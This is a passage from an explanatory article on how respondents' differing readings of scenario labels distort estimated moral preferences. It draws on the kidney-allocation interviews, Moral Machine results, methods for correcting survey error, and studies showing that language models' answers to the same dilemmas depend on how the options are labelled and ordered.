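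Some of the apparent shift in values could be a difference in how people read the scenarios. Someone who thinks a pedestrian is likely to be hurt will give more weight to physical damage, whatever her moral views. For a rough estimate, suppose that everyone who misread a non-critical drawing rated physical damage at 4.54, the average for the critical drawings. The people who read the drawings correctly must then have rated it at about 2.9 to produce the overall average of 3.58. If we keep those two ratings and raise the share of misreadings from 40% to 50%, as with the animations, the average rises to 3.74 without any change in how much people care about harm. Gros and colleagues observed 3.77. The same calculation for the car predicts a fall from 3.8 to 3.5, less than half of the actual fall, so the animations or the people who watched them must also have differed in some other way.

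## Can people weigh the same attribute for different reasons?

Some researchers ask people to explain their decisions as they make them, to find out whether they weigh an attribute for reasons the experiment's designers did not have in mind. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a donated kidney when there are too few for everyone.

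The interviewers asked participants to imagine that they sat on a hospital committee that was writing rules for allocating kidneys. Participants first discussed which facts about a patient should count. They then chose between two patients, three times over, and explained each choice. The descriptions gave six features:

- the years of life the patient could expect to gain from the transplant
- the number of dependents
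- the level of obesity
- weekly working hours after the transplant
- years on the waiting list
- the number of serious crimes committed in the past

The first pair was tailored to each participant and differed only in two features that the participant had called relevant. For example, one patient might have three dependents and one year on the list, and the other no dependents and seven years. The other two pairs were the same for everyone. They came from an earlier survey by Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, where respondents had been divided over them.

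| | Pair 2, patient A | Pair 2, patient B | Pair 3, patient A | Pair 3, patient B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 25 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Dependents | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the list | 5 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly working hours | 10 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Normal | Overweight | Underweight | Obese |
| Participants who chose the patient | 14 | 6 | 12 | 8 |

### What the features stood for

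"Years on the waiting list" is a very clear label, but participants cared about it for three different reasons. Five took a long wait as a sign that the patient needed a kidney urgently. Six considered how long the patient had already suffered, usually on dialysis, a treatment in which a machine cleans the blood several times a week. Four thought it fair for whoever had waited longest to go first. Ten people gave at least one of these reasons, and five of them gave two.

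Obesity mattered to ten participants because they thought it made surgery riskier or the transplant less likely to succeed. Two connected it with personal responsibility, and one of these two also mentioned the medical risk. These reasons could lead to different judgments about, say, a patient who gained weight because of a drug her doctors prescribed. The surgical risk is the same, but she is not to blame for the weight gain.

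Participants also differed in how they counted dependents. Some gave more weight to a patient with more of them. Three considered only whether a patient had any, and one of the three explained that losing a parent causes a child such enormous suffering that she did not want to weigh one child's loss against two. Another participant was concerned with how the patient would treat the kidney, and objected that having dependents "doesn't mean they're going to take care of the kidney".

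The label did not specify who the dependents were, either. Boerstler and colleagues had called them elderly dependents, but Keswani and colleagues describe the feature only as the number of dependents. At least two participants pictured children. One favoured patient A in the third pair partly because ten more years could make the difference between "leaving a child and leaving a young adult", a reason that would not apply to an elderly parent. In both shared pairs, patient A has one more dependent than patient B, and A was slightly more popular in the interviews (70% and 60%) than in the earlier survey (63% and 53% of choices). This would fit with people caring more about leaving children behind, but with only 20 interviews it could easily be chance.

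Past drinking came up in the open discussion, although it was not one of the six features. Some participants wanted to know about it because it might predict whether the patient would look after the new kidney. Others thought that patients who had ignored a warning should bear some of the consequences. A patient who has been sober for ten years should satisfy the first group, but the second group might treat her the same as a patient who stopped last month, because both did the same things in the past.

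The interviews are good evidence that these reasons exist, but not of how common they are. Two of the 20 participants mentioned responsibility for obesity. Even if the 20 had been a random sample of Americans, that count would be compatible with a true share between about 1% and 32%. They were volunteers from a paid survey website, mostly women and mostly liberal, and some may have had reasons they didn't mention.

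### One weight for several reasons

Researchers often summarise choices like these with a model that gives each feature a single weight. In the version Boerstler and colleagues used, the log odds of choosing patient A over patient B are

w₁(A₁ − B₁) + w₂(A₂ − B₂) + …,

where A₁ and B₁ are the two patients' values on the first feature, such as years waited, and w₁ is the weight that the respondent gives it.

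Suppose a respondent's weight for a year on the waiting list is 0.3. We can treat this as the sum of three parts, one for the urgency she infers from the extra year, one for the suffering and one for the patient's place in the queue. The parts might be 0.3, 0 and 0, or 0, 0.3 and 0, or 0.1 each. If the number of years is the only information about waiting in the description, respondents with any of these splits make the same choices.

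The parts matter in any case where they don't occur together. Suppose three patients differ only in the following respects.

| | Ruth | Tom | Maya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years officially on the list | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Years on dialysis | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Likely survival without a transplant | Several years | Several years | A few months |

Ruth should have joined the list eight years ago, but a clerk lost her form and nobody noticed for six years. A model with a positive weight for years on the list would give the kidney to Tom. People who agreed on every pair in a survey could disagree about this case. Someone who cares about suffering would choose Ruth, and someone who cares about urgency would choose Maya. Someone who cares about the queue would have to decide whether Ruth's place in it depends on the official record or on when she should have joined.

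At least one participant would probably have chosen Maya. This participant generally valued time on the list, but said that a new patient with one year to live must "trump somebody who's been on the list for 10 years" and who needs the kidney less.

A more flexible model can solve part of the problem. Suppose a respondent gives one point to any patient with dependents, however many, and none to a patient without. Fitting a constant weight by least squares to the six possible pairings of zero, one, two and three dependents gives 0.3 points per dependent. This understates her preference for a patient with one dependent over a patient with none, which is a full point. It also implies that she prefers three dependents to one by 0.6 points, when she has no preference between them. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) presents a model that learns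 how each person transforms a feature before weighing it. The researchers tested it on five simulated decision-makers who followed rules taken from the kidney interviews.

Even if a model correctly learns the shape of a preference, such as a threshold, we still have to guess the reason for it. Several participants ignored waiting time unless it reached five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Keswani and colleagues associate this threshold with concern about time spent on dialysis. But one participant explained it as the point "where you know morbidity becomes an issue", which sounds more like concern about urgency.

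Researchers can distinguish between possible reasons by varying them separately. *Allocation of transplantable organs* (Ubel, Jepson and colleagues, 2001) lists three reasons why people might give lower priority to patients whose drinking has damaged their liver: the patients caused their own illness, they have a poorer prognosis, or they are unworthy because they did something socially undesirable. *Social Acceptability, Personal Responsibility, and Prognosis in Public Judgments and Transplant Allocation* reports an experiment that separated such reasons for other behaviours. Across five versions of a questionnaire, the researchers varied the patients' prognosis and whether their behaviour had caused their organ failure. People were less willing to give organs to intravenous drug users than to smokers or people with high-fat diets, even when the drug users had the better prognosis. Whether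 the behaviour had caused the illness made no difference. So neither prognosis nor responsibility fully explains the reluctance, which a survey that listed only "drug user" and "smoker" could not have shown. Disapproval of drug use is the most obvious remaining explanation.

### Choices that change between sessions

A different problem is that people choosing between kidney patients, like respondents in ordinary surveys, don't always give the same answer twice. In the larger of their two studies, Boerstler and colleagues asked people to make 60 of these choices in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a different order. The analysis covers the 52 people who completed at least half of the questions.

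The researchers measured stability as the share of times a person chose whichever patient in a pair she chose more often. Stability was above 99% for three pairs with an obvious answer, and between 86% and 88% for three harder pairs, including the two that Keswani and colleagues later used. The lowest possible score is 50%, and someone who tossed a coin 20 times would average about 59%, so these answers were far from random. But only five of the 52 people were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

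Most of the instability seems to come from choices between patients whom the person valued almost equally. The researchers estimated each person's weights from their choices and used them to score the patients. The closer the scores of two patients, the more often people changed their minds (the correlation between stability and the gap in scores was 0.43 for the harder pairs). Part of this correlation may arise because the scores were based on the same choices. But people also took longer to give answers that went against their usual choice (an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1, for the third pair in the interviews), which suggests that they were hesitating rather than rushing.

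Instability and ambiguity are separate problems. Someone who always treats waiting time as a sign of urgency may choose the same patient in all ten sessions. Her stability is 100%, but an analyst who concludes that she thinks patients should be treated in the order they joined the queue is wrong. Someone else may have one settled reason for caring about each feature and still waver because the two patients seem almost equally deserving. Boerstler and colleagues point out that an indifferent person can choose differently on different days without changing her strategy. Repeating the question reveals this wavering, and averaging the answers reduces the noise, but neither shows why the consistent respondent chose as she did.

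Ambiguity can still cause instability. One of the kidney participants said that working hours should not matter, but while considering the second pair began to see them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Four of the 20 changed their minds in a similar way during the interview. Four said they needed more information to make a firm decision, and Keswani and colleagues suggest that people may fill such gaps with different assumptions at different times. We don't know how much of the instability in the survey came from this, because the survey recorded choices without reasons. Researchers could add the missing facts, repeat the same pairs and see whether the answers became steadier, though the new facts might also make some choices less close.

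### Hearing the reasons

Lee, Kang and Lee (2022) used a similar approach with vehicle dilemmas in *Human Driver's Reasoning on Moral Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*. For this think-aloud study, they asked 33 Korean adults to imagine driving towards an unavoidable crash and to say everything they thought and felt while deciding what to do. They based the scenarios on reports of real crashes in the United States.

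They found that people could choose the same outcome because of different values, and different outcomes despite sharing a norm. For example, several participants were concerned about the safety of their own vehicle. One felt responsible, as the driver, for limiting the harm to it. Another reasoned that if four child passengers were going to die, "there is a high probability that I will die as well". If both protected the car, an analyst who saw only their choices might conclude that both put their passengers first. Others were mainly worried about guilt, including one who did not want to kill anyone because "I don't think I can mentally handle such a situation". That is a reason to avoid hitting a pedestrian, but it is little evidence of how much the participant values the pedestrian's life compared with a passenger's.

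Lee and colleagues classified 14 participants as mainly concerned with safety, 10 with justice and 9 with the situation, especially guilt. These numbers are rough. When two raters sorted participants' remarks by the values they expressed, their agreement was only 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Explanations can be ambiguous too, and researchers have to interpret them just as respondents have to interpret labels.

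Think-aloud studies in health economics have changed how researchers interpret answers that look like mistakes. Health economists often use discrete choice experiments, which resemble conjoint experiments, and some include checks on whether respondents are rational. One check is whether people prefer more of a good thing to less, so a respondent who chooses the more expensive of two otherwise similar medical tests fails. In *Rationalising the 'irrational'*, Ryan, Watson and Entwistle (2009) listened to people as they made such choices and found that many "irrational" answers made sense given what respondents had inferred. Some had assumed that a more expensive test would be better.

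If people assume that a higher price means better quality, the weight on price combines their dislike of paying with their belief about quality, and these have opposite effects on their choices. A small weight could mean that people hardly mind the price, or that they mind it a great deal but expect better quality in return. Excluding the respondents who fail the test would not solve the problem, because others may make the same inference less strongly and still choose the cheaper option.

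Ryan and colleagues also found that people who seemed to base their choices on a single attribute did so because it mattered very much to them, not to make the task easier. Some of the kidney participants, however, seem to have been simplifying. One could not decide between the patients in the third pair and "in a spot of indecisiveness" went with the years of life gained. Both kinds of respondent may produce identical data, but only those who care very much about the attribute would be likely to stick to it if the choice were easier.

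### Why favour the young?

Age is perhaps the attribute with the most rival explanations. Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, ask why Moral Machine users favoured children. Users may have done so because children are vulnerable and less able to get out of the way, or because of the "fair innings" view that everyone should have the chance to live a certain number of years.

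To find out which considerations matter to people, Gros and colleagues showed 100 students and university staff traffic scenarios and asked them to rate possible reasons from 1 to 5. When lives were at risk, fair innings averaged 3.08 and vulnerability 3.55. We can't conclude that vulnerability matters more, because its score comes from scenarios about disabled pedestrians. The researchers conclude only that fair innings is one of the reasons people protect children. Ratings of fair innings varied widely. Their standard deviation was 1.53, and the largest possible on this scale is about 2.

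Giving priority to vulnerable people can favour the old as well as the young. Lasseter, Al-Janabi and colleagues (2018), in *The views of the general public on prioritising vaccination programmes*, interviewed 21 people in the west of England about which vaccines the government should fund. Many wanted to give priority to babies and the elderly because they saw both as vulnerable to disease. Others preferred to protect people who had more of their lives left. People with these two reasons would agree about a baby but disagree about an 80-year-old.

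*What are the views of Quebec and Ontario citizens* reports another reason for favoring younger patients. When asked how hospitals should choose between patients in a pandemic, most of the Canadian participants wanted to prioritize people who still had stages of life to live through. Some added that younger patients are more likely to recover, and others spoke of preserving new generations.

The table shows whom four of these reasons would favour if each were the only one that counted. For fair innings, it uses the philosopher John Harris's proposed threshold of 70 years, below which everyone has an equal claim.

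| Reason | A baby or a 40-year-old | A 40-year-old or an 80-year-old | A 20-year-old or a 60-year-old, each with ten years to live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability to disease | The baby | The 80-year-old | Neither |
| Years of life left | The baby | The 40-year-old | Neither |
| Fair innings | Neither | The 40-year-old | Neither |
| Stages of life not yet lived | The baby | The 40-year-old | The 20-year-old |

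*Healthcare Priorities* points out that a choice between a child and a 70-year-old can't show whether people want to give special priority to the young or lower priority to the old, so researchers also need comparisons with middle-aged people.

Researchers have come close to making the comparison in the last column. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* reports that people strongly preferred to save younger lives even when the length of future life was the same. This counts against the view that people favor the young only because they have more years left. If both patients were under 70, it also counts against Harris's version of fair innings. The preference fits the idea that the young have more stages of life ahead of them, provided that respondents believed the life expectancies they were given. Someone who doubted that a 20-year-old had only ten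 years to live could still be trying to save as many years as possible.

People can interpret even an exact age differently. Powell, Rowen and colleagues (2021), in *Valuing child and adolescent health*, asked 30 British adults how many years of life they would give up to avoid poor health, for themselves, for another adult and for a 10-year-old child. They were least willing to give up a child's years. In discussion, though, they did not strongly favour putting children's health ahead of working-age adults' health. They also found it hard to imagine the child, and differed in which child they imagined.

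## How far can different readings change the inferred value?

An experiment reports one number for an attribute, even if respondents understood its label in different ways. The error in that number depends on how many respondents read the label differently than intended and on what those respondents chose. No study has measured both for a moral dilemma, but hypothetical numbers can show how large the error could be.

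Suppose a dilemma pairs a plain man with a "large man", and the designers mean the large man to be unfit. A share q of respondents read the label this way, and among them the AMCE of fitness is t. The others picture someone tall and strong, and among them the AMCE is d. Because the AMCE is an average over respondents,

observed effect = qt + (1 − q)d.

Suppose 70% of respondents read the label as intended (q = 0.7) and slightly favour the fitter man (t = 0.10). The result then depends on how the other 30% respond.

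| What the other 30% do | d | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the man's size | 0 | 0.07 |
| Spare the plain man, because a strong man is likelier to survive the crash | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Spare the large man, because he could help the injured | −0.25 | −0.005 |

The respondents who read the label as intended care about fitness to the same degree in all three rows. But the effect can shrink, nearly double or disappear, depending on how the others misread the label.

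### Dividing by the share who understood

If the people who miss a label's meaning show no effect on average, the observed effect is qt, and dividing it by q gives t. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, use this calculation to correct for inattention. In one experiment they reanalyse, 376 people read about a planned Ku Klux Klan rally. An article that stressed public safety reduced support for allowing the rally by 35.9 percentage points, compared with one that stressed free speech. Nakamura and Imai estimate a reduction of 47.9 points among attentive readers, which implies that about three-quarters of respondents were attentive.

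The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimate of q. In another experiment, respondents read tips for spotting false news, and 65.6% answered all three comprehension questions correctly at the first attempt. After allowing for slips and lucky guesses, Nakamura and Imai estimate that 83.6% had taken in the advice. An observed effect of 0.10 would be corrected to 0.15 if q is 0.656 and to 0.12 if q is 0.836.

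Comparisons between studies have the same problem. Li and Gulotty found that pass rates on such questions ranged from 29% to 93% across a handful of political science experiments. If participants who failed did not react at all, a true effect of 0.20 would appear as 0.06 in the experiment with the lowest pass rate and 0.19 in the one with the highest.

Dividing by q makes more sense for inattention than for misreading, because someone who skips the word "large" can't react to it, while someone who takes it to mean "strong" can. Even people who fail a comprehension question may react to what they read. In a replication of an experiment on trade deals, Li and Gulotty found that the description of the jobs gained or lost affected respondents who could not correctly recall which country had done better. If d is 0.40, as in the second row of the table, dividing the observed 0.19 by 0.7 gives 0.27,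 which is even further from the true 0.10.

### False differences between countries and attributes

Misreading can also make two populations with the same values look different. Suppose that in two countries, people who take "executive" to mean high status favour the executive by 0.10, and people who picture an employer with hundreds of staff to support favour him by 0.40. In the first country 90% think of status, and in the second 60% do. The observed effects are

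0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.13 and 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.22.

A researcher would conclude that status matters much more in the second country, although people in the two countries differ only in what the word brings to mind. The stronger preference for executives among Moral Machine respondents in more unequal countries could have arisen this way, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

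Different readings of a label can even reverse a real difference between countries. Suppose the true effect is 0.20 in one country and 0.15 in another, and that 60% of people in the first and 95% in the second understand the label. If everyone else ignores it, the observed effects are 0.12 and 0.14.

The same arithmetic applies to attributes within one experiment. Suppose two attributes each have a true effect of 0.20. Respondents read the first as intended 95% of the time and the second 60% of the time, and otherwise ignore them. Their estimated effects would then be 0.19 and 0.12. A hospital that used these estimates to weigh the attributes against each other would give the first about 1.6 times the weight of the second, even though respondents valued them equally. Any ranking of attributes by their AMCEs is open to this error, because some labels are easier to understand than others.

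### When a label changes a second belief

Added inferences need a different formula, because they can distort the result even if everyone reads the label as intended. For a single inferred feature,

observed effect = direct effect + (weight of the inferred feature × difference in belief about it).

Suppose that status alone would lead respondents to favour an executive over a homeless person by 0.05, and that they would favour a parent over someone without children by 0.30. The scenario doesn't mention children, but respondents think there is a 70% chance that the executive has them and a 20% chance that the homeless person does. The observed effect is

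0.05 + 0.30 × (0.70 − 0.20) = 0.20.

Three-quarters of the apparent preference for high status is a preference for parents. If the scenario said that neither person had children and everyone believed it, the effect would fall to 0.05. If the statement only narrowed the gap in belief about parenthood to 20 percentage points, the effect would be 0.11.

Labels usually suggest several features, and each adds its own term to the total effect. Suppose respondents also favour people who have had a hard life by 0.25, and think this is true of 90% of homeless people and 10% of executives. That adds 0.25 × (0.10 − 0.90) = −0.20, and the total effect falls to zero. The researcher would report that status doesn't matter, even though respondents had considered status, children and hardship.

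Li and Gulotty argue that if people first form the intended belief and then infer other features from it, the experiment still correctly measures the total effect of that belief. On this view, 0.20 is the total effect of believing that someone is an executive, but a regulator who wants to know whether people value status for its own sake needs the 0.05 figure.

A label may also change some people's beliefs more than others'. Researchers can try to allow for this by measuring the change in belief and calculating the effect per unit of change. *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments* (2023) shows that standard estimates of this kind give more weight to people whose beliefs moved further. Suppose "executive" raises half of the respondents' ratings of a man's status by three points, and each point raises their probability of sparing him by 0.02. For the other half, the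 label raises the rating by only one point, but each point raises the probability by 0.06. The probability rises by 0.06 in both halves and the average change in belief is two points, so the estimate is 0.03 per point. The true average is 0.04, and the estimate is too low because the people who care most about status changed their beliefs least.

### How wrong could an estimate be?

A researcher who knows how many people misread a label, but not how they reacted, can still work out the range in which t must lie. The effect among those who misread it can't be lower than −1, where they always spare the other side, or higher than 1. Putting these two values for d into the first formula and solving for t gives

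(observed − (1 − q))/q ≤ t ≤ (observed + (1 − q))/q.

The table applies this to five of the Moral Machine's estimates, assuming that 90% of users read each attribute as intended. The telephone survey about housing and purchases suggests a similar figure for ordinary words, but nobody has measured the share of users who read the Moral Machine's icons as intended, and it could be much lower.

| Attribute | Published estimate | Range for t if q = 0.9 | Share who must read it as intended for the direction to be certain |
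|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.49 | 0.43 to 0.66 | More than 51% |
| Social status | 0.35 | 0.28 to 0.50 | More than 65% |
| Fitness | 0.16 | 0.07 to 0.29 | More than 84% |
| Gender | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.24 | More than 88% |
| Staying on course | 0.06 | −0.04 to 0.18 | More than 94% |

Strong effects are less vulnerable to misreading than weak ones. If 10% of users misread a label, they can shift the observed effect by at most 0.10, whatever its size. That is too little to reverse the preference for the young, but enough to account for all of the preference for staying on course.

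These ranges only cover the people who read the label as intended. If the others have different values, the effect researchers would have found had everyone understood the label could differ from the observed effect by up to 2(1 − q). For age, the range widens to between 0.29 and 0.69. Manski and Molinari (2008), in *Skip sequencing*, describe the same distinction for ordinary survey errors, using results that Horowitz and Manski derived in 1995. In their example, 7.3% of respondents in a 1990 survey of older American men reported needing help with bathing or showering. If up to a quarter of answers could be wrong, the true share is between 0% and 9.7% when errors are unrelated to whether someone needs help, and between 0% and 32.3% when they may be related.

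Knowing which answers are unusable, as well as how many, narrows the range. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) restates Horowitz and Manski's result for a trial that compares two treatments and in which researchers know which outcomes are unusable. The width of the range for the effect is the sum of the two treatments' shares of unusable outcomes. With 10% unusable under each treatment, the range is 0.20 wide, half the width of the range for age just given.

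Worst-case ranges can be too pessimistic to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that they often include zero, and that the statistician William Cochran tried them for missing survey answers in the 1950s but gave them up as too conservative. People who misread an icon are unlikely to all spare the same side every time. If the researcher can justify assuming that d lies between −0.3 and 0.3, the range for staying on course narrows to 0.03–0.10, and the direction is no longer in doubt. But that assumption needs its own evidence, since the example of the employer with hundreds of staff used a d of 0.40, which is outside that range and didn't seem extreme.

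The most important assumption is that the researcher knows q, or at least its minimum. Manski and Molinari call the mixture model "a formalism without content" until someone sets an upper limit on the share of errors. If q could be anything from 0.80 to 0.95, the cautious choice is 0.80, which makes the range for social status 0.19 to 0.69. The calculation also assumes one value of q for each attribute, but people may recognise a male executive more easily than a female one, or read "large man" correctly next to an athlete and incorrectly next to a plain man.

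### Why more respondents do not help

Recruiting more people doesn't change the proportion who misread the label. In the example where the true effect is 0.10 but the observed effect tends towards 0.19, an experiment with 400 choices would typically give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.09 to 0.29, which includes the true effect. With 40,000 choices, the interval would narrow to about 0.18 to 0.20 and exclude the true effect.

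Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, calls this an identification problem, meaning one that remains however large the sample becomes. He argues that such problems are often the main obstacle in research, and that scientists should report ranges instead of using assumptions they can't defend to get a single figure. The 95% confidence interval for the Moral Machine's age estimate is about 0.003 wide. If 10% of users misread the characters, the range in the table is about 70 times wider than that.

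### Correcting random mistakes

A related problem is that people sometimes choose the option they don't prefer, and statisticians have developed a correction for this. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) repeated eight published political science experiments. At the end of each, they asked the first question again with the two profiles in the opposite order. Though only moments had passed, respondents chose the same profile just 73% to 81% of the time, depending on the experiment.

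Suppose every answer has the same probability, τ, of being the opposite of what the respondent prefers. Two answers to the same question agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of (1 − τ)² + τ². If people agree with themselves 75% of the time, τ is about 0.15. Each mistake takes a choice from one side and gives it to the other, so

observed effect = (1 − 2τ) × true effect.

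This is the first formula, with a share τ of answers that show exactly the reverse of the true effect. A true effect of 0.50 would appear as 0.35, and dividing 0.35 by 0.70 gives back 0.50.

The correction matters most for comparisons between groups, because some groups answer less reliably than others. In many of the experiments, younger, non-white and male respondents were less reliable. When Clayton and colleagues corrected the differences between groups across all eight experiments, about 82% became larger, 12% became smaller and 5% changed direction. In one experiment, Republicans had seemed more opposed than Democrats to admitting migrants who worked as house cleaners, but after the correction Democrats were more opposed.

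The method assumes that mistakes on the two occasions are independent of each other and unrelated to which profile the respondent prefers. Clayton and colleagues also checked whether reliability depends on what the profiles contain, and found no systematic pattern except in highly artificial cases, which moral dilemmas may include. Boerstler and colleagues' respondents were much more consistent when one kidney patient was the obvious choice than in harder cases, so a single error rate would not have fitted both. Using the rate from hard choices to correct an easy one, such as a choice between people and pets, would exaggerate the effect. The correction is also inappropriate if people change their answers because their preferences waver. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge this in their appendix, though they think such wavering is unlikely in most conjoint experiments.

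### Why the correction misses a stable misreading

A respondent who always takes "large man" to mean a strong man will tend to give the same answer twice, so her answers count as free of error under this method. The same is true of someone who always takes years on the waiting list as a sign of urgency.

Clayton and colleagues discuss an extreme version of this problem, in which people always choose the opposite of what they prefer. Their answers would be perfectly consistent and would look exactly like those of people who made no mistakes, and the correction would make the estimate worse. Clayton and colleagues reject this possibility because real respondents are not perfectly consistent. Their argument shows that not everybody answers this way, but a minority could still consistently misread a label while everyone makes occasional random mistakes.

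Suppose both problems occur at once. As before, 70% of respondents read the label as intended and have an effect of 0.10, and the other 30% have an effect of 0.40, which averages to 0.19. Everyone also chooses the wrong option by accident 15% of the time. These accidents multiply the average effect by 1 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.70, so the experiment shows 0.13. Correcting for accidents restores 0.19, but the effect among people who understood the label is 0.10. The uncorrected 0.13 is closer because the accidents happened to offset part of the error from misreading.

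## Do language models read the descriptions as people do?

Researchers now put the same dilemmas to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and compare the answers with people's. A model can misread a description too, or respond to details that people would ignore, such as whether an option is called "Case 1" or "(A)". The comparison reveals a difference in values only if models and people understood the descriptions in much the same way.

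### From pictures to sentences

In *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2023) gave self-driving car scenarios to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. These models could only take text, so he adapted the written descriptions from the Moral Machine website and made them more detailed. In one example, the car will kill three elderly pedestrians "who were flouting the law by crossing on the red signal".

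A model is always told that a character is an executive, while some human users may have taken the drawing for an ordinary man. The text can also add a judgement, since "flouting" expresses disapproval, which a picture of a red light does not. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024), a later study of 52 models, found that GPT-4 favoured law-abiding pedestrians by about 0.6, compared with 0.35 for people. The wording could account for some of that gap.

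Takemoto noticed that models often had stronger preferences than people and suggested that they make "more uncompromising decisions". GPT-4's effects for saving humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones were above 0.9, while the human figures are 0.58 and 0.51. But Awad and colleagues found larger effects among users who opened the description, so we would expect models, which read the scenarios as text, to look more extreme than people even if they had the same values. The human figures also average over people who disagree. If three-quarters of people always spare the young and the rest always spare the old, the AMCE is 0.50, although each person would score 1 or −1. A model with an AMCE of 0.9 may therefore be no more uncompromising than a typical person.

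### Who counts as high status

The published human estimate for social status, 0.35, comes from comparing executives with homeless people. The studies of language models describe the attribute differently. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, wrote 460 short scenarios and translated them into 107 languages. Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024), in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, reused the Moral Machine's code and its translations into ten languages.

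| Source | High status | Low status |
|---|---|---|
| Published human estimate | Executives | Homeless people |
| Takemoto, 2023 | Pregnant women and executives, among others | Criminals, among others |
| Jin and colleagues | Executives and doctors | Criminals and homeless people |
| Vida and colleagues | Executives, for example | Criminals, homeless people, and men and women with no stated role |

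*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) describes status only as high or low and refers readers to Takemoto's earlier papers for how he built the scenarios.

These descriptions don't make clear which characters went into each calculation. Takemoto based the analysis on code from Awad and colleagues, as did Vida and colleagues. Awad and colleagues had left criminals, doctors and pregnant women out of their published figure, so the models' scores may leave them out too. If they don't, the models' scores and the human score measure different things. For example, bin Ahmad and Takemoto report that three Claude models favoured characters of lower status by about 0.3. If the comparison was between executives and homeless people, this might be sympathy for the poor. If it included criminals, the models may have been sparing criminals at the expense of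 executives or pregnant women, which would be much stranger.

The mismatch also affects these studies' overall measure of how far a model is from human preferences. Takemoto calculates this distance as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the model's and humans' AMCEs for the nine attributes. Suppose a model favours executives over homeless people by 0.10 and favours everyone else over criminals by 0.70. If half the status scenarios are of each kind, its status score is 0.40, close to the human score of 0.35. But the human score comes from comparing executives with homeless people, and on that comparison the model differs from people by 0.25. If it differs from people by 0.20 on each of the other eight attributes, its overall distance is 0.57 when the status score mixes both kinds of scenario and 0.62 when it uses only executives and homeless people.

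An error of that size matters for the 2026 study, which tested 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Takemoto found that distance falls by about 21% for every tenfold increase in model size. At that rate, a model would have to be more than twice as large for its distance to fall from 0.62 to 0.57. The trend may still hold, because every model was given the same scenarios and Awad and colleagues got a similar human figure when they restored the excluded characters. It would be distorted if larger models distinguish between criminals and other people more sharply than small ones do.

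Even with matching characters, a single distance doesn't show whether a model understood the descriptions. A model that chose at random would have an AMCE of zero for every attribute, and its distance from the human figures would be 1.07. Suppose another model has AMCEs of 0.9 for favouring humans and for favouring larger groups, 0.6 for favouring the law-abiding, and zero for age, gender, status and everything else. Many people say they want a car to treat personal features this way, but the model's distance would be 0.86, not much better than random choice.

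### Choosing "Case 1"

Some of the preferences that researchers found in models came from how the options were presented. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated Takemoto's experiment with Llama 2 and got almost identical results. When they changed only the names of the options, to "(A)" and "(B)", the model chose "(B)" in nearly all its valid answers, and most of its apparent values reversed.

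A model that always picks the second option ignores the characters, so it should have shown no preferences among them. It appeared to have some because the program that generated the scenarios did not distribute the characters evenly between the two cases. The higher-status side was in Case 1 in 6,237 scenarios and in Case 2 in only 2,070. A model that always answered "Case 1" would spare the higher-status side 75% of the time and appear to favour high status by 0.50, more than people do. It would also appear to favour the old over the young by about the same amount. In scenarios with passengers on one side and pedestrians on the other, the passengers were always in the same case, so a preference for pedestrians cannot be separated from a preference for an option's name.

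Oh and Demberg then generated new scenarios in which each kind of character was equally likely to come first. Two versions of the OLMo model now showed almost no preference on many attributes, because they chose "Case 2" at least 95% of the time whatever it contained. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the largest Llama model still had fairly consistent preferences on several attributes, but many of these differed substantially from those Takemoto had reported.

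The researchers also tested the balanced scenarios with 16 versions of the prompt, using changes that should not affect the answer. Some versions swapped the order of the options or the names attached to them, and others changed punctuation or asked which case was better "for you" instead of for autonomous driving.

| Model | Answers changed, "Case 1/2" versions | Answers changed, "(A)/(B)" versions | Same answer in all 16 |
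|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 48% | 58% | 0% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 20% | 41% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 34% | 42% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 16% | 25% | 12.6% |

Oh and Demberg conclude that the models cannot reason morally in dilemmas. That may be too strong for the largest model. It was most consistent about saving more lives and saving humans over pets, and its other answers may have varied because it had no strong preference, like the people who changed their minds about evenly matched kidney patients. The researchers also used a setting that makes a model's answers partly random, so some answers would have changed even with the same prompt. The models did well in simpler scenarios where the car could avoid killing anyone, so they could follow the instructions.

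All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be much steadier. Later studies have also taken precautions, such as presenting every pair in both orders (Jin and colleagues) or randomising which outcome comes first (Vida and colleagues). But if the 2026 study of model size kept the original arrangement, part of its trend could come from larger models relying less on the names of the options, rather than from their values becoming more human.

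### How large must an effect be?

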